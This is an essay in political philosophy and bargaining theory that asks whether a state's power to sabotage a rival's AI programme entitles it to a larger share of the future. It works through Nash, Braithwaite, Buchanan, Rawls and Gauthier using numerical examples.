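# Whether threat-based leverage should count in a just division of the future

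## The question and a worked example

Threat-based leverage is the advantage that a party to a negotiation gains from its ability to make the other side worse off. Economists and political philosophers have long disagreed over whether this advantage gives its holder a moral claim to a larger share of whatever the parties are dividing, or only a better chance of getting one. The disagreement now applies to the competition between states over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that falls behind may be unable to match the leading state's AI systems but may still be able to damage them, for instance by disabling the data centres where the leader trains them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to use that ability to deter a rival's bid for dominance. Suppose the two states negotiate over how to divide the long-term future, meaning the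 territory, energy, political influence and eventually the resources of space that advanced AI would let them command. Does the lagging state's power to destroy the leader's gains entitle it to a larger share of them?

Leverage, in the broad sense, is anything a party can do, or refuse to do, that gives others a reason to concede more to it. A state has leverage if it has a scarce mineral or engineers the leader would like to hire. Sabotage capacity is a narrower kind of leverage, the power to destroy or delay another party's gains, usually at some loss to oneself. The question is about sabotage capacity, though some of the answers cover leverage of every kind.

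### Prediction, stability and justice

People who say that threats "matter" in a negotiation may mean any of three things. They may be predicting that a state able to do damage will get more. They may mean that an agreement will not hold if it gives such a state less than it could get by refusing. Or they may mean that the state ought to get more, so that a smaller share would wrong it. Neither of the first two claims implies the third. One can predict that a shopkeeper will pay a protection racket, and even accept that no smaller payment would stop the racketeers from breaking his windows, without thinking that they have a right to the money.

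The claims are easy to confuse in bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies negotiated divisions, because the same formula can express more than one of them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a formula can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will agree to, judged by its accuracy, or as a prescription, much like an arbitrator's ruling. Kıbrıs attributes the predictive reading to John Nash, the mathematician who founded the field, but Nash's own wording is less clear-cut. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out to find how much satisfaction each bargainer "should expect to get", but he also called the results "fair bargains".

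Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, ask which agreements parties with unequal power can reach, whatever the moral merit of those agreements. They reserve moral assessment for the conditions from which the bargaining starts. The philosopher John Rawls's phrase "to each according to his threat advantage" is the best-known label for a division that simply follows power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, an entry on theories that derive morality from agreement among self-interested people, a contract may produce such a division if nothing constrains the starting position, and the outcome may then not be moral at all.

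### The bargaining problem

Two parties face a bargaining problem when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. A description of the problem consists of the set of possible agreements, each written as a pair of payoffs, and the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and bargaining over the tariff it will charge on European goods in the meantime. If the talks fail, the country keeps its existing tariff and stays outside the Union.

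Either party can block an agreement, so neither has a reason to accept less than its disagreement payoff. The divisions that give both parties at least that much form the enforceable range. The surplus is the amount an agreement yields beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division, given the possible agreements and the disagreement point.

Nash's solution selects the agreement at which the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point is largest. He derived it from a short list of conditions:

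- The parties do not settle for an agreement if another would make both better off.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- The result does not depend on the scale on which one measures each party's satisfaction.
- Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves their choice unchanged.

The rule becomes simple when the parties can make side payments in something that both value in proportion to its amount. If S is the surplus and x is the part that goes to one party, the product of the gains is x(S − x), which is largest when x is half of S. Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that with side payments all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions, including Nash's, coincide. From any given disagreement point, each recommends the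 largest equal gain for both sides.

Esteban and Sákovics disagree with the equal split. They imagine two siblings with an inheritance of ten euros, who would waste seven on lawyers if they fought and end up with two and one. Splitting the seven-euro surplus equally gives the siblings 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the stronger sibling still has more power when they bargain over the surplus. The siblings could first agree to take the two euros and the one euro they would get from fighting, but they would then face the same quarrel over the remaining seven, with the same unequal prospects. Repeating the step until nothing remains gives 6.67 and 3.33. This is a serious point about prediction, but it changes only how power affects the division of the surplus and doesn't settle what a party may count as its power. Equal division has the advantage of isolating that second issue,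 because once the splitting rule is fixed, only the disagreement point can change the shares.

### Walking away and doing damage

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The worst a bargainer can do is decline the deal, like a buyer who leaves one stall in a bazaar for the next, so sabotage cannot arise. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

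In the later theory, as Kalai and Kalai describe it, each party first names what it would do if the talks failed. These hypothetical actions fix the disagreement point, which the parties then use to apply the bargaining solution. Each party therefore chooses the threat that will bring it the most under that solution. A threat may be worth naming even if it would be painful to carry out.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the method with two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns three dollars per customer and the other earns one. If both go to the beach, they split the customers and make 300 and 100 dollars. If the low earner goes to the airport instead, the high earner makes 600 and the low earner 80, for a total of 680. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, so the surplus is the 280 dollars above the 400 they would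 make there together. Each should end up 140 better off, with 440 and 240. To reach this division, the high earner keeps the beach and pays the other 160 dollars to go to the airport.

The low earner's presence at the beach costs the high earner a good deal, but the low earner would go there even without bargaining, because 100 dollars is more than 80. Kalai and Kalai note that the threat matches what the vendor would do anyway only because of the numbers they chose. In other cases, a party's best threat is something it would never do for its own sake, and we then have to distinguish two disagreement points. At the walk-away point, each party declines to cooperate but does not harm anyone to gain a concession. At the threat point, each party carries out the threat that most improves its bargaining position.

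The line can be hard to draw when the parties are states. Esteban and Sákovics observe that parties usually can't just walk away, as they could in a bazaar, that failure to agree leads to another round of non-cooperative behaviour when they must keep dealing with each other, and that a country can't choose its neighbours. Still, refusing to sell a rival computer chips is different from destroying the chips it already has.

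### Leader and Trailer

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice between these two points. Leader is ahead in advanced AI and Trailer is behind. If they agree, they have 100 units of future resources to divide. Each side values every unit equally, and either can transfer units to the other. If they fail to agree and Trailer does nothing, Leader has 60 units and Trailer has 10. If Trailer instead sabotages Leader's programme, Leader has 20 and Trailer has 5. Assume Leader has no threat of its own that would improve its position.

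Under equal division, Trailer gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. If T is Trailer's disagreement payoff and L is the other party's, Trailer's share is T + (100 − L − T)/2, which simplifies to (100 + T − L)/2.

| | Walk-away point | Threat point |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's disagreement payoff | 60 | 20 |
| Trailer's disagreement payoff | 10 | 5 |
| Surplus | 30 | 75 |
| Leader's share after equal division | 75 | 57.5 |
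| Trailer's share after equal division | 25 | 42.5 |

The dispute is over the 17.5 units between 25 and 42.5. In the formula, only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters, so a threat helps Trailer whenever carrying it out would hurt Leader more than it hurts Trailer. Sabotage would lower Trailer's disagreement payoff by 5 units and Leader's by 40. That narrows the gap by 35 units, and Trailer gets half of that.

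None of the extra units comes from anything Trailer adds. An agreement yields 100 either way, and the surplus grows from 30 to 75 only because the alternative has become worse. Leader ends up with 57.5, less than the 60 it would have had if Trailer had walked away and left it alone. At the walk-away division of 75 and 25, both states do better than they would alone. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a similar contrast to separate threats from trade. Both parties to a trade can agree that neither the deal nor the means of securing it made the world worse, whereas the target of a threat may think the threat made the world worse even if nobody carries it out.

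The example is simplified. If the talks had failed, Trailer would prefer 10 units to 5, so its threat is credible only if it can commit itself to an action it would then regret. Kalai and Kalai add that their result requires risk-neutral parties and binding agreements, which are hard to secure between great powers. The figures also depend on the splitting rule. On the reasoning of Esteban and Sákovics, if a fight over any remaining amount would always come out in the same proportions, Trailer would get about 14.3 units from the walk-away point and 20 from the threat point, which narrows the gap to 5.7 units.

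Treating value as proportional to resources is a further simplification. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models the United States and China as caring about the order of magnitude of their resources, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. Each power has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. Each values that gamble the same as a certain 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000 each. The deal is attractive because the winner is uncertain, and the surplus shrinks as one side's victory becomes more certain. Between Leader and Trailer the lead is already settled, so Trailer can no longer offer insurance against losing the race, and more of its bargaining position comes from the harm it could do to Leader.

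A division made at such a moment could last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically feasible. The essay *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a single country could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one by seizing unowned resources in the solar system and outgrowing everyone else without a war. These are conjectures about technology that does not yet exist, but if they are even roughly right, the power relations of a few years could fix shares that later generations cannot renegotiate.

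### Five answers

On one view, threats set the just shares because rational agreement begins from a position that includes what each side could do to the other. Trailer's just share on this view is 42.5.

In his theory of justice, the philosopher David Gauthier measured each party's gain from agreement against a starting position, or baseline, that excludes gains from predation. His proviso forbids anyone to improve their own situation by worsening that of others.

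A more technical approach is to design bargaining rules that give no weight to the power to destroy, so that acquiring this power doesn't increase a party's share.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that bargaining power has no place in justice, because claims of justice rest on features of persons, such as their needs. On that view, neither 25 nor 42.5 has any special standing.

One could also hold that threats limit only which divisions will last. On this view, Trailer's ability to sabotage may make a just division unachievable, but it doesn't make that division less just.

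## The case for letting threats set the shares

The view that threats set the just shares takes its mathematics from Nash's 1953 theory, in which the parties' own threats fix the disagreement point. Nash was describing two people "whose interests are neither completely opposed nor completely coincident", which also fits two states that would both gain from a settlement but prefer different terms.

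### How the threat game works

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes Nash's model as a two-stage game. Both parties first commit to threats, and then each states the payoff it demands. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded; otherwise, both carry out their threats.

On its own, the demand stage has many equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither party gains by changing only its own. If one side insists on 70 units out of 100, the other can do no better than ask for 30, and the same is true of 60 and 40. Nash chose among these by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible, then letting that uncertainty shrink to zero. The demands that remain are those of his 1950 solution, with the threats as the disagreement point. Real negotiators may not reason their way to that solution,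 but if both expect it, neither has a reason to depart from it.

A party choosing its threat in the first stage can therefore work out the shares that would result from each pair of threats. With side payments, only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the shares, so each party picks the threat that most increases its own disagreement payoff minus the other's. One party's gain in this stage is the other's loss, so the choice of threats is a purely competitive game within a larger cooperative one. Adam and Ehud Kalai's cooperative-competitive value is based on the same separation between competition and cooperation.

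All this assumes that threats are binding. John Harsanyi, the economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash, defined cooperative games as games in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. In an earlier passage that Kuhn and colleagues quote, Nash wrote that a player who threatens another player, B, must "be compelled to carry out his threat if B fails to comply", because he would not usually want to carry it out for its own sake. The model needs something like an umpire to enforce threats. States have no umpire, so they would have to bind themselves by other means, such as standing orders that are hard to revoke or a reputation too valuable to lose.

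### When both sides can do damage

So far in the running example, Leader has had no useful threat. Suppose Leader can also strike Trailer's AI programme. The table shows, for each pair of threats, the payoffs if the talks fail and the shares that would result from dividing the surplus equally.

| If the talks fail | Leader's payoff | Trailer's payoff | Leader's payoff minus Trailer's | Leader's share | Trailer's share |
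|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 60 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Only Trailer sabotages | 20 | 5 | 15 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Only Leader strikes | 55 | 0 | 55 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Both act | 18 | 0 | 18 | 59 | 41 |

Leader wants a wide gap between the payoffs. Threatening a strike widens it from 50 to 55 if Trailer makes no threat, and from 15 to 18 if Trailer threatens sabotage. Trailer wants a narrow gap, and threatening sabotage narrows it from 50 to 15, or from 55 to 18 if Leader threatens a strike. Each threat is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does, so the threat point is 18 and 0. Agreement adds a surplus of 82 units and each side takes 41, which makes the final division 59 to 41. Neither state has destroyed anything, so all 100 units remain to divide.

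With its new weapon, Leader recovers only 1.5 of the 17.5 units it had lost to Trailer's threat. Trailer is behind in AI and would be left with nothing if both acted, but it has the stronger threat because Leader has much more to lose.

The result depends heavily on commitment. If the talks failed and neither state had bound itself, Leader would do better not to strike, getting 60 rather than 55 if Trailer had not acted, and 20 rather than 18 if it had. If Leader did not strike, Trailer would also do better not to act, getting 10 rather than 5. Reinhard Selten, the third winner of the 1994 prize, held that a rational plan must remain the best course at every point the game could reach. Both threats fail that test, so the disagreement point returns to 60 and 10, and Trailer's share returns to 25. Someone who thinks justice gives Trailer 41 must therefore hold that Trailer is due 16 of those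 units because it can bind itself in advance.

The theory also covers more than two parties. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every group of players chooses a joint threat, and a rule called a settlement function turns the threats into a final outcome. When players can make side payments, two axioms single out one such function. It is closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it would add to the groups it might join. Trailer could gain from recruiting other lagging states, since their joint threat would also count.

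### Two musicians and a thin wall

R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, applied this kind of reasoning to ethics in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, live in adjoining flats with very poor soundproofing. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew improvises jazz on the trumpet. Each has only the hour from nine to ten in the evening for recreation. Neither can move out, and neither has a legal way to silence the other. Braithwaite wanted a principle for dividing the evenings that would produce as much satisfaction as possible while keeping the distribution fair.

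Each man likes best to play alone, and next best to listen while the other plays alone. Luke likes both playing at once least, while Matthew likes silence least. The figures below express these preferences on Braithwaite's scale and reproduce his answer.

| On a given evening | Luke's satisfaction | Matthew's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 5 | 8 |
| Luke plays alone | 35 | 12 |
| Matthew plays alone | 20 | 40 |
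| Neither plays | 10 | 4 |

Each man's best threat is to play every evening. Neither would enjoy carrying it out, because each would rather listen than join in when the other is already playing. Luke gets 20 points from listening and 5 from joining in, while Matthew gets 12 and 8. Playing together instead of listening therefore leaves Luke 15 points worse off, but Matthew only 4. From the threat point of 5 and 8, both men gain equally, by about 21 points each, if they take turns, with Matthew playing 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke playing the other 17.

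Matthew thus gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, not because he likes the trumpet. If one keeps the scale and the rule of equal gains but starts from silence, the numbers are reversed, and Luke gets 26 evenings to Matthew's 17. The choice of disagreement point determines the division here, as it does between Leader and Trailer.

Luke and Matthew can't pay each other in money, so Braithwaite also had to decide how to compare a point of satisfaction for one with a point for the other. He treated as equal the gains each man would make by switching from the plan that best protects himself to the plan that most limits his neighbour, while the neighbour plays safe. If each man's worst outcome instead counts as 0 and his best as 1, Matthew gets 16 evenings out of 23, or about 70 per cent instead of 60. The size of Matthew's advantage depends on a debatable choice of scale, but he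 has an advantage on both of these scales.

### James Buchanan's natural distribution

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan imagined people with no agreement and no property rights. Each divides their effort between producing goods, taking goods from others and guarding what they have, and adjusts the division until no further shift would leave them better off. Buchanan called the resulting pattern of holdings the natural distribution. It is stable but wasteful, because the effort that goes into taking and guarding goods produces nothing. Everyone can therefore gain from a contract to disarm, and in his account this contract creates the first property rights.

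The contract starts from the natural distribution, so people who have done well out of raiding will want compensation for giving it up. Suppose, in a variation on the running example, that Trailer can steal from Leader. Trailer spends 4 units on raids that bring in 10, while Leader loses those 10 units and spends another 6 on guards. Leader falls from 60 to 44, and Trailer rises from 10 to 16. If both disarm, they save the 10 units they spent on raids and guards, and dividing these equally gives Leader 49 and Trailer 21. Trailer would reject a return to 60 and 10, since it can get 16 by raiding. For this reason, James Buchanan accepted that some goods might have to change hands before both sides would disarm.

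James Buchanan's starting point, the natural distribution, differs from the threat point Harsanyi used in how it treats pure destruction. The natural distribution includes only predation that benefits the predator. In the original example, sabotage leaves Trailer 5 units worse off and brings it nothing directly, so Trailer would not engage in it, and the natural distribution would be 60 and 10. Measured from there, Trailer's share is 25. A defender of the larger share can't rely on Buchanan without showing that sabotage would be worthwhile even if no one made a concession. That might be true in a real contest, where crippling the leader's programme could leave unclaimed resources open for the trailing state to take.

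### Why justice might follow power

One argument for basing just shares on what the parties can do to each other is that they will reopen any other division. Esteban and Sákovics trace this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people should seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it and may otherwise use all the advantages of war. A social contract has to be acceptable to everyone who will live under it, so it will at least partly reflect the distribution of power. James Buchanan made a similar point about existing agreements. People compare what they hold with what they could expect if the whole arrangement collapsed and had to be renegotiated, and the larger the gap, the more they stand to gain by forcing a renegotiation.

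The example gives this argument limited support. If Leader and Trailer settle on 75 and 25, Trailer already has more than the maximum of 10 units it could get by refusing. The division is therefore unstable only if stability requires more than a minimum payoff for each side. If it does, the division is fragile, but showing that it is also unjust requires the further premise that principles of justice must be ones that self-interested parties would follow without outside enforcement.

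A more powerful argument is that every other baseline assumes a contested morality, whereas what each party can do is at least a question of fact. The walk-away point credits Leader with 60 units, but this requires some account of why those units are Leader's. Perhaps it obtained them by hiring away Trailer's engineers, blocking its purchases of chips, or racing to claim resources in space that belonged to nobody. Classifying these acts as competition but sabotage as an attack presupposes rules about property and permissible rivalry, and the two states may disagree about those rules. If the agreement is meant to establish the rules, assuming them at the start seems circular.

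This argument is good against anyone who thinks the walk-away point is morally innocent, but it is weaker as a defence of the threat point. Counting every available action, including those that would kill large numbers of people, is a moral position on what may earn a reward. The facts about power also don't determine a division on their own. Trailer gets 41 units only because the surplus is divided equally, and equal division comes from Nash's condition that parties in identical positions get identical gains. A rule that depended only on power could give a quite different division. On the reasoning of Esteban and Sákovics, Leader would end up with everything if every fight over a remaining amount came out in the same proportion as the threat point of 18 and 0. A defender who accepts 41 units for Trailer is relying on some idea of equal standing, and must explain why equality governs the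 surplus but not the starting position.

The argument with the most moral appeal is that threats protect people whom others would otherwise ignore. Suppose Trailer has nothing Leader wants, so the two states have 70 units between them whether or not they reach an agreement. Trailer then gets 10 units if threats don't count and 26 if they do. A state with nothing to trade may have no other way to make a technologically dominant rival consider its interests, and if the division is permanent, the difference between 10 and 26 will matter for a very long time.

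But the protection goes only to those who can do damage. If Trailer had no means of sabotage and Leader kept its ability to strike, the same rule would reduce Trailer's share of the 100 units from 25 to 22.5. The rule would also give nothing to people who depend on Trailer but have no say in its threats. The moral appeal seems to come from the thought that Trailer's people have claims Leader should not ignore. Any such claims would hold even if their state could not sabotage anything, so the threat is at best a means of getting what they were already owed.

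### Who meant to predict and who to justify

Among those who worked out the mathematics, only Braithwaite plainly offered it as moral guidance. He wrote for moral philosophers and proposed his division of 26 evenings to 17 as fair.

Nash's view is harder to classify. In his 1950 paper, he equated a solution with how much the opportunity to bargain "should be worth" to each person. Kuhn and colleagues record that he returned to the idea at the Nobel seminar more than forty years later. He imagined a theory that could take any situation, with its possibilities of cooperation, binding agreements and threats, and determine "what it is worth to all the players". He gave labour disputes and international politics as examples. Such a valuation resembles the price a careful buyer would put on the opportunity to bargain. It assumes rational players, so it is not quite a forecast, and it does not show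 whether the players deserve what they get.

Game theorists call a theory "normative" when it gives advice to rational players, and a recommendation to name a cruel threat can be normative in that sense. This usage makes it easy to mistake strategic advice for a principle of justice. The axioms can be misread in the same way. Under one of the two that Nash added in 1953, a player can't improve its payoff by eliminating some of its own strategies. This is sensible as a claim about bargaining with binding threats, because a party that gives up a weapon has fewer ways to put pressure on the other. But if it were a principle of justice, a state could never earn a larger share by disarming, which few people would accept without argument. Esteban and Sákovics suspect that bargaining theorists came to rely on normative axioms because their descriptions of the conflict contained too little detail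 to yield a prediction.

Harsanyi used the threat point in his theory of rational bargaining, but he derived his ethics from choice under complete uncertainty about one's own position. As *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen, 2011) notes, this derivation leads to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise overall welfare. Someone who doesn't know whether they will make or receive the threat has no reason to favour the side with the better threat. Harsanyi's work therefore gives little support to the claim that threats create moral entitlements.

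James Buchanan's position falls somewhere between description and moral argument. His account of anarchy describes how people would behave, but he also denied that an outside observer could judge an outcome by any standard other than the agreement of those involved. If agreement is the only standard, and people start from the natural distribution, then the rights they agree to are as legitimate as rights can be. This is a moral position, even though he reached it by declining to take any other moral position.

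### Rawls's objection

John Rawls replied to Braithwaite's book in a long note in *Justice as Fairness* (1958). He changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example, making Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he liked. "Certainly something has gone wrong", Rawls wrote, adding that "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote more generally that to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

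Rawls accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how rational, amoral egoists might behave. He objected to taking people's preferences and relative positions as given and then calling the result fair. His objection also covers cases without threats, such as the drummer's. The drummer would play every night even if Luke didn't exist, and he has no reason to bargain because Luke's silence is worth nothing to him. So the example also counts against using what each party would do if left alone as the baseline. Anyone who accepts Rawls's judgement about the drummer should hesitate to treat the absence of threats as enough to make Trailer's 25 units just.

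Rawls proposed that people first agree on the principles by which they will judge all their complaints, instead of bargaining over a particular case. Each person may propose principles, knowing that they will bind him in future circumstances he can't foresee. A trumpeter who proposes that the less sensitive neighbour get more evenings to play must accept the same rule if an even less sensitive drummer moves in upstairs. Rawls compared this to designing a practice in which your enemy will assign your place. He applied the word "person" to nations as well as individuals, so the procedure extends to states. A government that wanted the capacity for sabotage to earn a larger share would have to accept that principle even when its own data centres were exposed.

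Rawls still excluded bargaining power in his later work. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage from his restatement of his theory, in which he says that the conditions for a fair agreement between free and equal persons must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including political power, wealth and native endowments. His reason was that accidents of history should not shape the principles that will govern everyone from now on.

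None of this quite explains why a rule that tracks threat advantage fails to be a principle of justice at all, rather than just an unattractive one. A 2005 article in the philosophy journal *Dialogue* granted that Rawls's verdict is intuitively plausible but argued that it is hard to explain, since bargaining of this kind underlies many interactions that institutions already regulate. The verdict is hardest to explain for anyone who thinks of morality as a way of resolving conflicts to everyone's advantage. If the stronger party has to gain from the rules too, it may seem that the rules must reflect its strength. The burden of proof then seems to fall on those who hold both that morality works to everyone's advantage and that it must cancel all differences in bargaining power.

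Rawls's early paper is open to this challenge. Rawls began with mutually self-interested people and assumed that they were "sufficiently equal in power and ability" that none could normally dominate the others. Under that assumption, each has a prudent reason to accept impartial rules, since a biased rule might work against them. That reason weakens if Leader's advantage is about to become permanent, because Leader can foresee that a rule protecting the weaker side will never protect Leader. The remaining reason is the moral one, that Trailer's people count as much as Leader's, and someone who sees justice only as mutual advantage will ask where that premise came from.

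Fisher and McClennen try to base more of the argument on self-interest. On their reading of Rawls, people start with an equal distribution and rationally move to an unequal one that makes everyone better off. Among the divisions where no one can gain without someone else losing, they choose the most equal. Fisher and McClennen argue that the bargaining model behind this step must rest on rational cooperation, not threat advantage. But the equal start comes from the premise that differences in talent and endowment are morally arbitrary. Trailer and Leader could reject that premise without reasoning badly about their own interests, so the argument answers the challenge only for those who already accept a moral limit on the starting position.

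One can either give up the idea that justice must be to everyone's advantage, or let power affect the shares and accept Matthew's extra evenings. Gauthier tried to avoid both. He kept mutual advantage as the test of justice but rejected both James Buchanan's and Harsanyi's starting points for bargaining.

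## Gauthier's proviso: no credit for gains made by worsening others

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to show that rational people who care only about their own interests would still accept moral limits on how they pursue them. He treated moral rules as the terms of a bargain they would strike. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, divides the theory into three problems: how rational bargainers would share the gains from cooperation, why they would then keep the bargain, and what position they would start from. Chapter VII of Gauthier's book deals with the starting position. Gauthier thought that a fair bargaining procedure could not make up for an unfair start, because the unfairness would carry through to the result.

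### What the proviso forbids

Gauthier's rule for the starting position goes back to John Locke, who held that a person could take land from the common stock only by leaving "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick read this as a ban on worsening anyone else's situation. Gauthier found that too strict, since people can sometimes avoid harming others only by taking a loss themselves. His own proviso "prohibits worsening the situation of others" except where "this is necessary to avoid worsening ...", and even then one must keep the harm to others as small as possible. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, treats a second wording as the central one, which forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". Locke's condition applied to acquiring land and goods. Gauthier's covers all dealings between people who hope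 to cooperate, but it doesn't protect those with whom nobody wants to cooperate.

Gauthier decides whether one person has worsened another's situation by asking what the second person could have expected if the first had been absent. A state that develops a vaccine and keeps it to itself leaves its neighbour no worse off than if the state did not exist. The proviso allows this, however many lives the vaccine would have saved, because failing to improve someone's situation is different from worsening it. A state that profits from spreading the disease violates the proviso.

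The test also applies to one's own gains. In Gauthier's example, two people fish the same river. The one upstream dumps waste in the water, so the one downstream catches fewer fish. If they have no other dealings, the dumping doesn't break the proviso, because the polluter is no better off than if there were nobody downstream. Once they start to trade, the pollution increases demand for the polluter's fish by cutting the downstream catch, so the polluter gains from the damage and has to pay for it.

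Gauthier's proviso lets people benefit from their natural abilities, because they could use their own strength and intelligence if nobody else were around, though they could not use anyone else's. Gauthier imagined sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, who between them cover every combination of clever or stupid, strong or weak, energetic or lazy, and well or badly supplied. The luckiest Crusoe has not made the unluckiest worse off, so under the proviso he owes him nothing. The proviso rules out predation but leaves natural inequalities in place, including those that Rawls wanted to keep from shaping the terms of agreement.

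### From the baseline to a division

With the baseline fixed, Gauthier divides the gains by a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could have without pushing the other below its baseline. If Leader's baseline is 60 and Trailer's is 10, Leader claims 90 of the 100 units and Trailer claims 40. They can't both have what they claim, so each has to concede something. If a party has baseline b, claim c and final share s, its relative concession is (c − s)/(c − b), the fraction of its claimed gain that it gives up. The rule selects the agreement that makes the larger of these fractions as small as possible.

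At 75 and 25, Leader and Trailer each give up 15 of the 30 units they had hoped to gain, or half. At 80 and 20, Leader would give up a third and Trailer two-thirds. Any other division also makes one side give up more than half, so in this example Gauthier's rule gives the same result as Nash's.

The two rules can differ when the parties cannot pay each other, as with Braithwaite's musicians. On Braithwaite's figures, Nash's 1953 theory would give Matthew about 93 per cent of the evenings. Minimax relative concession would give him about 64 per cent starting from the same threat point, where both men play, and about 56 per cent starting from silence. Leader and Trailer can transfer units freely, so for them only the baseline matters.

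If the baseline excludes sabotage, Trailer gets 25. Both wordings of the proviso lead to this result, but for slightly different reasons. The first wording forbids an actual attack, because Trailer doesn't need it to avoid a loss. The second does not forbid it, because the attack would leave Trailer with 5 units instead of 10, so Trailer would not be bettering itself. Torek points out that the proviso, read this way, allows people to do great harm to others as long as they don't profit from it. But a bargain that gave Trailer credit for sabotage would leave Leader with less than if Trailer had left it alone. Trailer would then be profiting from the power to make Leader worse off, which is the kind of advantage the proviso is meant to exclude.

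### What Leader may owe

The proviso also applies to Leader. Suppose Trailer would have had 25 units without Leader's advance in AI and has only 10 because of it. If this violates the proviso, Leader must give Trailer the missing 15 before bargaining begins. The baseline becomes 45 for Leader and 25 for Trailer. The surplus is still 30, and dividing it equally gives Leader a total of 60 and Trailer 40.

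| What the baseline includes | Leader's baseline | Trailer's baseline | Leader's share | Trailer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage and no compensation | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| No sabotage, and Leader repays 15 units | 45 | 25 | 60 | 40 |
| Trailer's power to sabotage | 20 | 5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Trailer ends up with nearly as much as it would get through sabotage, but for a different reason. The extra 15 units repay a loss that Leader caused. Leader would owe them even if Trailer had no means of attack, and would owe no more if Trailer built better weapons. If Trailer would have had only 10 units anyway, Leader would have nothing to repay.

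Whether Leader owes anything depends on whether out-competing someone counts as worsening their situation, which is open to dispute. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop would have been better off if the rival had never opened, so by the absence test the rival has worsened the shopkeeper's situation. But the rival would have done even better without a competitor, so it hasn't gained from the shopkeeper's presence. Gauthier reasons similarly about a farmer who cultivates land that someone else would otherwise have used, writing that the other person's loss is "incidental to the benefit I receive". If Leader would have had its 60 units whether or not Trailer existed, it seems to owe nothing for winning the race. It would still owe for gains it could not have made without Trailer, such as gains from stealing Trailer's designs.

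The river example supports the opposite conclusion. The polluter has to pay once the two people intend to trade, and states negotiating over the long-term future intend to cooperate. Leader could reply that competition is different from pollution, since Gauthier held that a perfectly competitive market needs no moral constraints. But a race between two states for a lasting strategic advantage is very unlike a perfectly competitive market, and Leader's success may leave Trailer with far fewer options than a shopkeeper has after losing some customers.

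The figure of 25 is also hard to establish. It is based on a scenario in which Leader exists but has not pulled ahead, whereas Gauthier's test removes the other party altogether. Without Leader, Trailer might have had no imported chips and less published research to build on, and might have ended up with fewer than 10 units. Because the two economies developed together, nobody can say with much confidence what each would have produced alone.

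### Whose resources are they?

Leader may have no better claim than Trailer to some of its own 60 units. Gauthier thought the proviso could support exclusive rights to land and goods. He imagined several families who share an island until one woman, Eve, proposes to keep part of it for her family. Because her holding is secure, she can farm it intensively and live on a small area. The others do better than before on the remaining land, and they can trade with her. Eve has therefore not worsened their situation, but anyone who restored common use would take away benefits that most of them now enjoy.

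Torek argues that this doesn't give Eve a right to exclude others. Someone could take part of her crop if he compensated her for her labour and for the use she had planned to make of what he took. She would then be no worse off than if he had never existed, so the proviso would not forbid it. An owner in the ordinary sense could refuse to sell at that price. Someone Eve had forced onto poorer land could even take some of her crop without paying, as long as he took no more than he had lost, because he would only be returning to the position he would have had without her.

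Torek makes a similar point about James Buchanan's simplest model, in which a scarce good falls from the sky onto two people. If one person weren't there, the other would pick up her portion, so by the absence test he gains nothing from her by taking it. Torek concludes that the proviso gives people wide liberties to use natural resources but few rights to keep others from using them.

This objection is strong if much of the future's value lies in resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose 20 of Leader's 60 units are resources in space that it would simply reach first. If Leader can't count them as its own before an agreement, its baseline falls to 40, and equal division gives Trailer 35 units. Trailer might also be free to take some of these resources for itself. That would not justify the sabotage in the example, which would leave Trailer with 5 units and restore nothing it had lost.

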